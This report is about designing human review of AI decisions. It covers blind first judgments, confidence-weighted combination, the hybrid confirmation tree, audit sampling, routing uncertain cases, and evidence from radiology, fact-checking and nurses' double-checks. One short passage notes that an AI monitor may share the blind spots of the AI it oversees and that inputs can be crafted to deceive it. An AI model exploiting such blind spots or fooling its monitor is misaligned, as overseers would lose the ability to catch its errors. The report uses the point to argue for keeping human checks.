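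- **Tiebreak:** A second dermatologist decides, because one answer is "cancer" and the other is "harmless". If the two answers had matched, the clinic would have accepted them.
- **Averaging:** A program averages the two probabilities, gets 35%, and reports "harmless".
- **Weighting by confidence:** A program combines the answers, giving each one more or less weight depending on how sure the judge is and how often that judge has been right when that sure.

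Revision and tiebreaks need only verdicts. In both methods a person approves every final answer, which can matter legally because the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Averaging and weighting need probabilities or confidence ratings, and weighting also needs past cases with known answers.

### Averaging and weighting by confidence

Averaging two judgments never gives more confidence than the surer judge had alone. If the dermatologist and the AI both give an 80% chance of cancer, the average is 80%. But if cancer and a harmless mole were equally likely beforehand and the two judges relied on separate evidence, each judgment amounts to odds of 4 to 1, and together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both relied on the same blurred photograph, the second judgment adds nothing and 80% is about right.

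The right formula for combining judgments depends on how much evidence the judges share. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study what they call correlation neglect, in which people mistakenly treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a formula that combines judgments using estimates of their overlap from past cases. They had 145 people sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers gave a probability for every category. The researchers used pictures with known answers to estimate how much weight each judge's confidence deserved, whether the judge was a person or a classifier, and how closely the judges' scores moved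 together. The formula then used these estimates to calculate the most likely category for each new picture.

On the most distorted pictures, the formula was right 63.6% of the time when it had only the two verdicts. Adding the person's confidence rating raised this to 68.6%, adding the classifier's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. A three-level rating takes reviewers little effort to give, so a designer may as well collect it.

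The correlation between a person's scores and a classifier's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people. A person and a classifier could therefore do better together than two people or two classifiers, but only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this formula with a simpler one that multiplies each judge's vote by their confidence and by a weight learned from past cases, then adds up the results. The new formula beat the older one and ran in seconds. But on the same kind of pictures, ignoring confidence did not make the results worse, which Yáñez and colleagues attribute to classifiers that gave high probabilities too often.

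Confidence did matter in Yáñez and colleagues' second task, in which neuroscientists and language models had to tell a real research summary from one with altered results. Adding a person always improved a team of models when the formula for combining judgments used confidence, but not when it ignored confidence. The models were three versions of Llama 2, chosen because they were only slightly better than the people. The researchers expect people to contribute less when the model is much stronger.

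Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, developed a way to combine an AI's probabilities with the verdict of a reviewer who gives no probability, using a record of the reviewer's past mistakes. Suppose a reviewer says "cancer" for 90% of cancers and 20% of harmless moles. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the AI's, a verdict of "cancer" multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.5. An AI estimate of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, becomes 13.5 to 7, or about 66%.

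Combining lists of possible diagnoses needs a different formula. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) first used a program to match different names for the same disease. They then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on, and multiplied the points by a weight based on the source's accuracy. If a doctor lists gout and then arthritis, and an equally accurate model lists arthritis and then infection, arthritis wins with 1.5 points.

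Across 2,133 written cases, adding a language model's diagnoses to those of one or more physicians consistently improved the combined list. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones may miss fewer diagnoses.

Two theoretical papers are less encouraging. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that once the correlation between two judges passes a threshold, combining their answers by confidence can't beat the better judge. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that Steyvers and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes the formula's weights are known exactly. In practice a manager has to estimate them, which makes improvement harder.

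### The hybrid confirmation tree

When both people and the AI answer independently, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls the tiebreak rule the hybrid confirmation tree. The paper compares it with AI advice, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision.

They reused ten datasets from earlier experiments instead of running a live trial. The datasets contained 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. For each case, they took every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI. If the first person's answer matched the AI's, the researchers accepted that answer. Otherwise, they used the second person's. They compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

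| Task | AI accuracy | Tree's gain over advice (points) | Cases needing a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer (20 dermatologists) | 83% | 4.7* | 35% |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer (109 dermatologists) | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| Judging news headlines | 52% | 3.0* | 48% |
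| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1* | 25% |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 84% | 0.3* | 30% |

*The 95% interval includes zero.

Across all ten datasets, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice (interval 3.73 to 5.27). The paper's results section gives the share of cases that needed a tiebreaker as 22% to 49%, but its supplementary figures put the lowest rate at 20%, for the expert colonoscopists.

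Four of the datasets also included people who saw the AI's explanations. The tree was more accurate than these people in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews, on which unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance. The people who beat the tree by the most, 6 points, had seen the AI's verdict with a statement of its accuracy.

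A live trial could turn out differently, because none of the people in these datasets knew that their answers would be used in a tree. A first reviewer who knows that an AI is also checking the case might take less care, and a tiebreaker who knows that a case is in dispute might take more.

### Calculating the accuracy of each rule

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI. If everyone's errors are unrelated, the tree reaches the right answer in three ways. The first person and the AI are both right, or only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, or only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. The accuracy is the sum of the three probabilities:

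*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

With AI advice, the outcome of a disagreement depends on whether the person switches. Let *r* be the share of right advice that people follow when it contradicts them, and *w* the share of wrong advice. Assuming that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with, the accuracy is

*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *r*

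Across the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI followed it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Tiebreakers chose the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. The table applies these rates to a person who is right on 75% of cases and an AI that is right on 80%.

| Who is right at first | Share of cases | Tree, unrelated errors | Tree, observed tiebreaks | AI advice |
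|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the person | 15% | 11.25% | 7.05% | 12% |
| Only the AI | 20% | 15% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Neither | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Right in the end** | | **86.25%** | **81.25%** | **78.8%** |

If errors were unrelated, the tree would beat advice by more than 7 points. With the observed tiebreaks, that lead shrinks to about 2.5 points. The tree is only slightly better than the AI alone, and advice is slightly worse.

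The advice rates are partly estimates. In four of the ten datasets, nobody recorded an answer both before and after seeing the advice, so Berger and colleagues inferred the rates by comparing people who had advice with people who didn't.

### Do tiebreakers judge the AI better, or just follow it more?

Berger and colleagues explain the gap with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The theory separates how well people can tell right advice from wrong advice (*d′*) from how reluctant they are to follow any advice (*c*):

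*d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*w*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*r*) + *z*(*w*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often, and a positive *c* means they tend to reject advice.

With the average rates of 34% and 20%, *d′* is 0.43 and *c* is 0.63. People could barely tell right advice from wrong and were reluctant to follow either. Berger and colleagues likewise conclude that people discriminate poorly and take too little advice. In 37 of 41 comparisons, their model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better.

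Tiebreakers took the AI's side 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. By the same calculation, their *d′* is 0.48, hardly better than that of the people who received advice, but their *c* is −0.31. These estimates are rough because they use averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that the tree's advantage comes mostly from siding with the AI more often.

If so, a manager could get much of the gain without a second person by persuading reviewers to switch more often. In the example above, people with the same *d′* of 0.43 would reach 81.1% if they switched at the best possible rate, almost the same as the tree's 81.25%. But they would then reject only about a third of the wrong advice that contradicted them, compared with 80% now.

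### Why the tree catches fewer of the AI's mistakes

When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. The tree was more accurate than advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. In 1,000 such cases, the tree would get about 80 more right than advice where the AI was right and about 27 fewer where it was wrong. At these rates, advice is better if missing one of the AI's mistakes is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

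The rule is part of the problem because the tree corrects an AI mistake only if two people in a row get the case right. If each is right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will correct 56% of the AI's mistakes. A person who sees the AI's advice and rejects 80% of its wrong suggestions will correct 60%, and a person working alone will correct 75%.

The rest comes from shared errors. Tiebreakers were right only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, so they often made the AI's mistake without having seen its answer. At that rate, the tree in the example would correct only about 35% of the AI's mistakes.

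This is a serious weakness when the purpose of review is to catch rare, dangerous errors. Suppose an AI approves 20 dangerous drug prescriptions and the first pharmacist objects to 14 of them. If tiebreakers back the pharmacist 47% of the time, they will stop about 7, and 13 will reach patients. If a single objection were enough to stop a prescription, only 6 would. (The 47% is an average over all kinds of mistakes, so the rate for dangerous ones could be higher or lower.)

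*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, shows how to adjust the tree for this. Many AI systems produce a probability, which a threshold turns into a yes or no. If the AI classifies a case as cancer, the tree does too as long as at least one of the two people agrees. If the AI classifies it as harmless, both people have to judge it to be cancer to overrule the AI. Lowering the threshold makes the AI classify more cases as cancer, so one person's suspicion is enough more often.

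At a threshold of zero, the AI classifies every case as cancer, so one person's suspicion is always enough. But every case that the first person calls harmless then needs a second opinion, and in a screening programme that is nearly all of them. A threshold of about 10% might be a reasonable compromise. In code or plan review, where there may be no usable probability, the manager can let any specific safety objection block the release until someone shows that it is wrong.

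### What the tiebreaker should see

The tiebreakers in *Beyond AI advice* saw only the case, so the rates of 71% and 47% apply to blind tiebreakers. The data can't show what would happen if tiebreakers saw both answers or knew which one came from the AI.

There is a good argument for not telling tiebreakers which answer is the AI's, since knowing might push them towards always siding with it. Across the ten datasets, the AI and the tiebreakers were each right in about 62% of the disagreements between the AI and the first person. A tiebreaker who always sided with the AI would therefore have been about as accurate overall, but would have caught none of its mistakes.

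But a tiebreaker who sees only the case may miss a decisive fact that the first reviewer found, such as an allergy on page 40 of a patient's record. The two-step workflow also avoids this problem. Once the tiebreaker has locked in an answer, the system shows both earlier answers with their reasons, in random order and without identifying who gave them.

The style of the reasons may still reveal which answer is the AI's, so the system could reduce both answers to a verdict and a list of evidence. To test whether knowing the source matters, a manager could tell randomly chosen tiebreakers which answer came from the AI. Similarly, in one of the skin cancer experiments that Berger and colleagues reused, dermatologists received advice described as coming from either an AI or other doctors.

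As with routing by confidence, the tiebreaker should also review a random sample of the remaining cases, which here are those where the first reviewer and the AI agreed. In the example, about 8 of every 100 agreed answers are wrong, and the tree has no other check on them.

### What tiebreaks cost and who should make them

In the tree, a second person decides only the cases on which the first person and the AI disagree, so the average number of people needed per case is 1 plus the share of those cases. If each person is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the tree needs 1.35 people per case and is right 86.25% of the time. A majority vote among three people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, would need about 2.4 people per case and would be right 84.4% of the time.

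*The hybrid confirmation tree* reports a similar saving on six real datasets. The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the majority vote and was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six.

The tree costs more than AI advice. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, it would need about 330 tiebreaks per 1,000 cases and give about 45 more correct decisions than advice, or one extra correct decision for every seven to eight tiebreaks. If a tiebreak costs £20, the tree is worth using when an extra correct decision is worth more than about £150.

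Berger and colleagues recommend using the strongest expert as the tiebreaker. They divided the participants in five experiments into low, middle and high performers, and compared the tree with giving AI advice to the first person.

| First person | Low-performing tiebreaker | Middle tiebreaker | High-performing tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle performer | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
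| High performer | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

With a weak tiebreaker, the tree did worse than giving everyone advice. The gains from strong tiebreakers are probably overestimated, because the researchers seem to have ranked people by the same unaided answers that they then used as tiebreaks, so someone who was just lucky on those cases would count as an expert.

If no judge sees another's answer, putting the expert second saves money but doesn't change the tree's accuracy, because the tree always gives the answer that at least two of the three judges chose. Suppose a junior doctor is right on 75% of cases and costs £10 per case, a senior doctor is right on 90% and costs £40, and the AI is right on 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the tree is right 91.5% of the time in either order. It costs £24 per case with the senior doctor second, because they see only the 35% of cases where the junior doctor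 and the AI disagree. With the senior doctor first, it costs £42.60.

The senior doctor will probably be right on fewer than 90% of the disputed cases, since these tend to be harder. Even a perfect tiebreaker would leave 50 of the 85 remaining wrong answers in every 1,000 cases uncorrected, because the junior doctor and the AI both got those cases wrong and the senior doctor never sees them.

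## Deciding how much independence to keep when the AI is more accurate

When an AI is more accurate than the people who check it, a blinded reviewer corrects some of its mistakes but objects to a much larger number of its correct answers. Showing the reviewer the AI's answer reduces both the corrections and the objections, so a manager has to decide how many needless objections to accept for each mistake caught.

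### What a weaker reviewer fixes and spoils

Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no cases, and a blind reviewer is right on 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong and 85% of the rest. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer correctly answers 20 of the 50 the AI gets wrong, but incorrectly answers about 142 of the 950 the AI gets right. Always using the reviewer's answer would add 2 percentage points of accuracy and remove 14.25, lowering accuracy from 95% to 82.75%.

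This can still be worthwhile if a missed error is at least about seven times as bad as a wrong override (14.25 / 2 ≈ 7.1).

The same figure comes from two simpler ones. The odds that the AI is right are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The reviewer objects to 40% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, so an objection is 2.67 times as likely when the AI is wrong. Dividing 19 by 2.67 gives 7.1. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer objects to, the break-even cost ratio is

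((1 − *e*) / *e*) × (*f* / *c*)

The manager can instead send every disagreement to a tiebreaker. About 16% of cases then need one, and the AI is wrong in only one in eight of those. Always siding with the AI would settle 88% of the disagreements correctly, so a tiebreaker who is right less often than that makes the results worse than the AI's own. At the average tiebreak rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, overall accuracy would fall to about 92%.

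The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the AI.

| AI's error rate | Mistakes fixed per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Break-even cost ratio | Share of disagreements where the AI is wrong | Tiebreaker accuracy needed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 120 | 1.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 40 | 135 | 3.4 | 23% | 77% |
| 5% | 20 | 142.5 | 7.1 | 12% | 88% |
| 1% | 4 | 148.5 | 37 | 3% | 97% |

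The lower rows of the table probably overstate the reviewer's performance. As an AI improves, its remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot, so the reviewer may catch less than 40% of them.

### How people do when they work with a stronger AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation.

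Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either one alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one study they describe, the AI was right on 73% of items in each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

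These experiments mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, with a 95% interval of −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain mistakes.

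Neither analysis tests blind review directly. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results are therefore strong evidence against giving the final decision to a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI, but weak evidence about reviewers who answer without seeing the AI's output and can only raise objections.

### Why a better AI did not help radiologists

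In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from a 2019 image classifier, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

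Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history did improve the radiologists' estimates, so they had useful information that the AI never saw. Statistically combining each radiologist's own estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than using either alone.

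Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as separate evidence although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. That is three times the usual risk, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise their estimate. But the radiologist may already have seen the faint shadow that the AI reacted to and put the chance at 50%. A score of 30% may be low for an X-ray that looks this suspicious, in which case the estimate should go down. The radiologists tended to raise their estimates after predictions between 20% and 60%, where a correct calculation would have lowered them.

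The researchers conclude that, unless training can fix these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. This argument for blinding holds however serious missed errors are, because the radiologists' estimates were better when they didn't see the AI's uncertain predictions. But the conclusion also implies taking radiologists off many of the cases where the AI is confident.

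### Deferring to the AI and auditing a sample

One response to this evidence is to accept the AI's answers and have people review a random sample of cases without seeing those answers. Reviewing every case costs money, and a weaker reviewer may make the answers worse on average. Reviewing a sample costs little and still shows whether the AI is getting worse.

Suppose a team audits 300 cases a month, using the reviewer from the first example and a tiebreaker who is always right. The audit will confirm about 6 mistakes a month if the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, and about 12 if the error rate doubles to 10%. A manager who investigates whenever the monthly count reaches 10 would have about a three-in-four chance of noticing the increase in any given month, and would have about one false alarm a year while the error rate stays at 5%.

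The tiebreaker is essential here. A manager who tracked only how often reviewers disagree with the AI would see disagreements rise from about 49 to just 52 a month, because most disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes.

Auditing corrects hardly any mistakes. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 cases a month and makes a dangerous mistake on 10 of them. A monthly sample of 300 will contain one about every three months, and a reviewer who catches 40% will find one about every eight months. Even if the reviewer finds no dangerous mistakes in 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, because the reviewer misses most of them.

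Auditing is therefore adequate when each mistake does little harm or someone can undo it later, as with the tags on a photo archive, but it's a poor safeguard when a single mistake can do lasting damage.

### Keeping blind review where mistakes are costly

Many decisions exceed a break-even ratio of seven. If an AI approves a dangerous combination of drugs, the patient may die, whereas if a pharmacist wrongly objects to a safe one, someone has to phone the doctor. The ratio in this case is in the thousands, so a reviewer who is much less accurate than the AI is still worth having.

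The harm from a wrong override also depends on what happens after the reviewer objects. A patient may go without a needed medicine if the pharmacist's objection cancels the prescription, but the harm is usually small if it only holds the prescription for an hour. A manager who wants to keep a reviewer less accurate than the AI should therefore first limit the harm a wrong objection can do.

Average accuracy can also be the wrong target because people judge some mistakes more harshly than others. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give the example of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. A 2023 report found that its taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ones in San Francisco. About a week later, one dragged a pedestrian roughly 20 feet, which a human driver would not have done. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and General Motors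 later abandoned the project.

Lehner and Yeo give the example of an invented hospital where, among every 1,000 patients, an AI leads doctors to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. It also prevents 90 false alarms and causes 70. Counting only the diagnoses, the service is worth 0.40 on their scale with the AI and 0.18 without it. But missed cancers often lead to an investigation, while correct diagnoses rarely do. Lehner and Yeo assume that 80% of the misses caused by the AI become known, compared with 1% of the cancers found because of it, and that each known miss hurts the hospital six times as much as a known success helps it. The service with the AI is then worth only 0.15 to the hospital, so the hospital would do better without the AI even though patients would do worse.

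A log of blind first judgments could change this, because it shows what each doctor would have decided alone. If every case in which the AI changed the outcome came to light, and the other numbers stayed the same, the AI's value to the hospital would rise to about 0.54. The hospital would have a record of the AI-caused misses, but also of the 90 false alarms the AI prevented. (The true diagnoses would have to become known too, which is often hard.)

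Critics of blind review can reply that the hospital's embarrassment shouldn't decide what care patients get. That is a fair objection to giving up a beneficial AI, but not to recording a first judgment. A more practical objection is that people who settle disagreements all day may start siding with the AI automatically, because most disagreements are false alarms. The share is seven out of eight in the original example, and it would be 97 out of 100 at an AI error rate of 1%.

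Another reason to keep people involved in safety work is that an AI monitor may share the blind spots of the AI it monitors, and someone may design inputs to deceive the monitor (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*). The monitor's accuracy on past cases may then be a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases that matter.

### Giving people only the uncertain cases

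The third option is to let the AI decide when it is confident and send the rest to blind reviewers. Suppose the AI marks 100 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain and is wrong on 30 of them. The reviewer would correct 12 of those errors but change about 10 or 11 correct answers to wrong ones, so letting the reviewer overrule the AI would help even if both kinds of error are equally bad. The AI's 20 mistakes among the 900 confident cases would go uncorrected.

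Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this approach on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with a link to a web search. The AI, GPT-4o, gave each statement a probability of being true. In a first experiment, all 1,501 participants saw this probability. They did worse than the AI when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. The researchers used this result to design several procedures, which they tested on new participants.

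| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |

In the fourth row, people knew only that 57% of the statements they received were true. They did about as well as people who saw a probability for each statement, and the 0.2-point gap could be due to chance. Across all statements, this procedure took an average of 16 seconds of human time per statement, compared with 48 seconds when people checked everything without the AI.

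Uncertain predictions worsened people's performance in the radiology experiment and made little difference here. Both results suggest that hiding an uncertain verdict does little harm, and a reviewer can still see the AI's evidence.

The gain may shrink as models improve. An August 2026 revision of the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues estimates what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o. The best procedure would still give people some cases, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate uses the earlier participants' results, not a new experiment.

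A more basic problem is that the AI's confidence may not reveal its mistakes. Xu and colleagues gave 1,586 questions to GPT-5-mini and to people recruited online, with at least three people answering each question. The questions covered expert knowledge, factual claims, long documents and detecting deception. On the 952 questions held out for testing, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

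Humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. If that share applies to the test questions, people would have corrected about 29% of the AI's mistakes and spoiled right answers worth about 28 points of accuracy. Perfectly routing each question to the human or the AI would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The best rule based on confidence reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions.

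Xu and colleagues found that the AI's confidence was distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers. On the questions about deception, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. In the example of 1,000 cases, with a score like that, about 5 of the AI's 50 mistakes would be among the 100 cases sent to people, and the break-even ratio would return to seven.

The experiment was far too small to establish whether a gain of 0.4 points is real. The participants were not experts, and people with relevant training might correct more mistakes, particularly on the science questions. People did slightly better than the AI on one of the deception sets (83.3% against 81.7%). They noticed manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats, so a routing rule could use the type of case as well as the AI's confidence. The researchers also suggest looking for signs inside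 the model that it is confidently wrong.

### A decision procedure

1. **Measure three rates.** Have reviewers answer cases with known answers blind. Record how often the AI is wrong, what share of its mistakes the reviewers catch, and what share of its right answers they object to. If reviewers catch 20 out of 50 mistakes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%, which puts the break-even ratio between about 5 and 11.
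2. **Check that objections are informative.** If reviewers object to right answers as often as to wrong ones, they are no more use than a coin toss, so find different reviewers or let the AI decide.
3. **Estimate the cost of a missed mistake.** Compare it with the cost of a needless objection under the rule the team will actually use, such as a delay or a second opinion.
4. **Work out the cost of each corrected mistake,** separately for uncertain and confident cases.
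5. **Compare the total work with the staff available.**

For the fourth step, suppose a blind review costs £5, a tiebreak costs £20, and the tiebreaker is always right. As before, the AI marks 100 of every 1,000 cases as uncertain, and 30 of its 50 mistakes are among those 100.

| Cases under blind review | Reviews | Tiebreaks | Cost | Mistakes corrected | Cost per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
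| 100 uncertain cases | 100 | 22.5 | £950 | 12 | £79 |
| 900 confident cases | 900 | 140 | £7,300 | 8 | £913 |

If a missed mistake costs less than about £79, the AI should decide every case and the team should audit a sample. Between £79 and £913, people should do blind reviews of the uncertain cases and a random sample of the confident ones. Above £913, they should review every case. If reviewers caught only 20% of the AI's mistakes, the two thresholds would rise to about £138 and £1,805.

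At 100,000 cases a year, reviewing everything would take 100,000 blind judgments and about 16,000 tiebreaks. A team that can't staff this should review every case in the categories where a mistake would do the most harm, such as prescriptions for children, however confident the AI is. It can then divide the remaining cases by the AI's confidence.

If a team has 500 cases a year, the AI will make only about 25 mistakes, too few for the team to learn much from a small sample. Reviewing every case blind for the first year would cost about £4,125 and give the team its own estimates of the three rates to use in deciding whether to continue.

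## Keeping first judgments genuine under workload

Requiring reviewers to answer before seeing the AI's answer works only if they think about the case first. A reviewer with a long queue can comply in seconds by entering anything, and the log may look the same as if they had considered the case.

### How a first judgment becomes a formality

Suppose reviewers at an insurance company must accept or reject each claim, and give a reason, before the system shows them the AI's decision. A reviewer who has fallen behind can enter "accept" every time and change it after seeing the AI's decision. They can paste the claim into a chatbot in another window and copy its answer, or give "documents support the claim" as the reason for every claim. A colleague may also tell them the AI's decision.

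Copying the AI's verdict does the most damage, because the log then shows a person and an AI in agreement, and a tiebreak rule closes the case although nobody has examined it. A reviewer who always enters "accept" also lets through every claim that the AI wrongly accepts, but disagrees with the AI whenever it rejects one, so those cases still reach a tiebreaker.

People take shortcuts even without a queue of cases. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 doctors who had to answer first broke the instructions at least once. Time pressure probably makes this worse. In research at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, described in Communications of the ACM, people reported relying on AI more when they were short of time or knew little about the subject.

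### Independent double-checking of medicines

The closest well-studied case is the independent double-check that many hospitals require before a nurse gives certain drugs. A second nurse compares the prepared dose with the doctor's order and repeats any calculation, without hearing the first nurse's result.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study in which her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to children in one hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.0% of them got one. For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by asking "Can you check this 5 mg of morphine?" The other 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

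The checks made no detectable difference to errors. Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020) reports 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. These rates are high because the study counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

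The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether genuine independence would have helped. An earlier systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. According to Zhao and colleagues, only three of the studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks.

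Westbrook's team later ran a simulation in which pairs of nurses did check separately. The pairs found 78% of the planted errors, compared with 66% for nurses checking alone. If each nurse in a pair had still found 66%, and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 89%. One possible reason for the gap is that some errors are hard for everyone to notice. Westbrook blames social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, and reports that individual nurses were about 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. Independent double-checking helped experienced nurses but not those with less than five years' experience. Nurses overwhelmingly said independent double-checking wasn't feasible on a busy ward.

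Social loafing could also affect reviewers who know that an AI is checking the same case. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* notes that many hospital staff see sharing responsibility as the main purpose of a double-check.

A second person can also talk the first out of a correct objection. In a 2018 simulation that Patient Safety Solutions describes, 33% of nurses in the double-check group noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those working alone. In some cases, though, the first nurse was suspicious but the second, usually older and more experienced, persuaded them to carry on. This is another reason for people to record their answers before discussing a case.

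One American children's hospital eventually stopped requiring independent double checks. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021), in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety*, report that its teams had completed at least four projects in five years to get nurses to do them. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, then studied what happened when a unit dropped the requirement. Across 37,968 high-risk doses, double-checking did not lower the rate of medication errors or deaths, according to Patient Safety Solutions. A double check took 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.94 for a single check. Deaths are too rare and have too many causes for such a comparison to rule out a small benefit. The result also applies to the checks as nurses actually did them.

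### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Programmers reviewing AI-written code face a similar overload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

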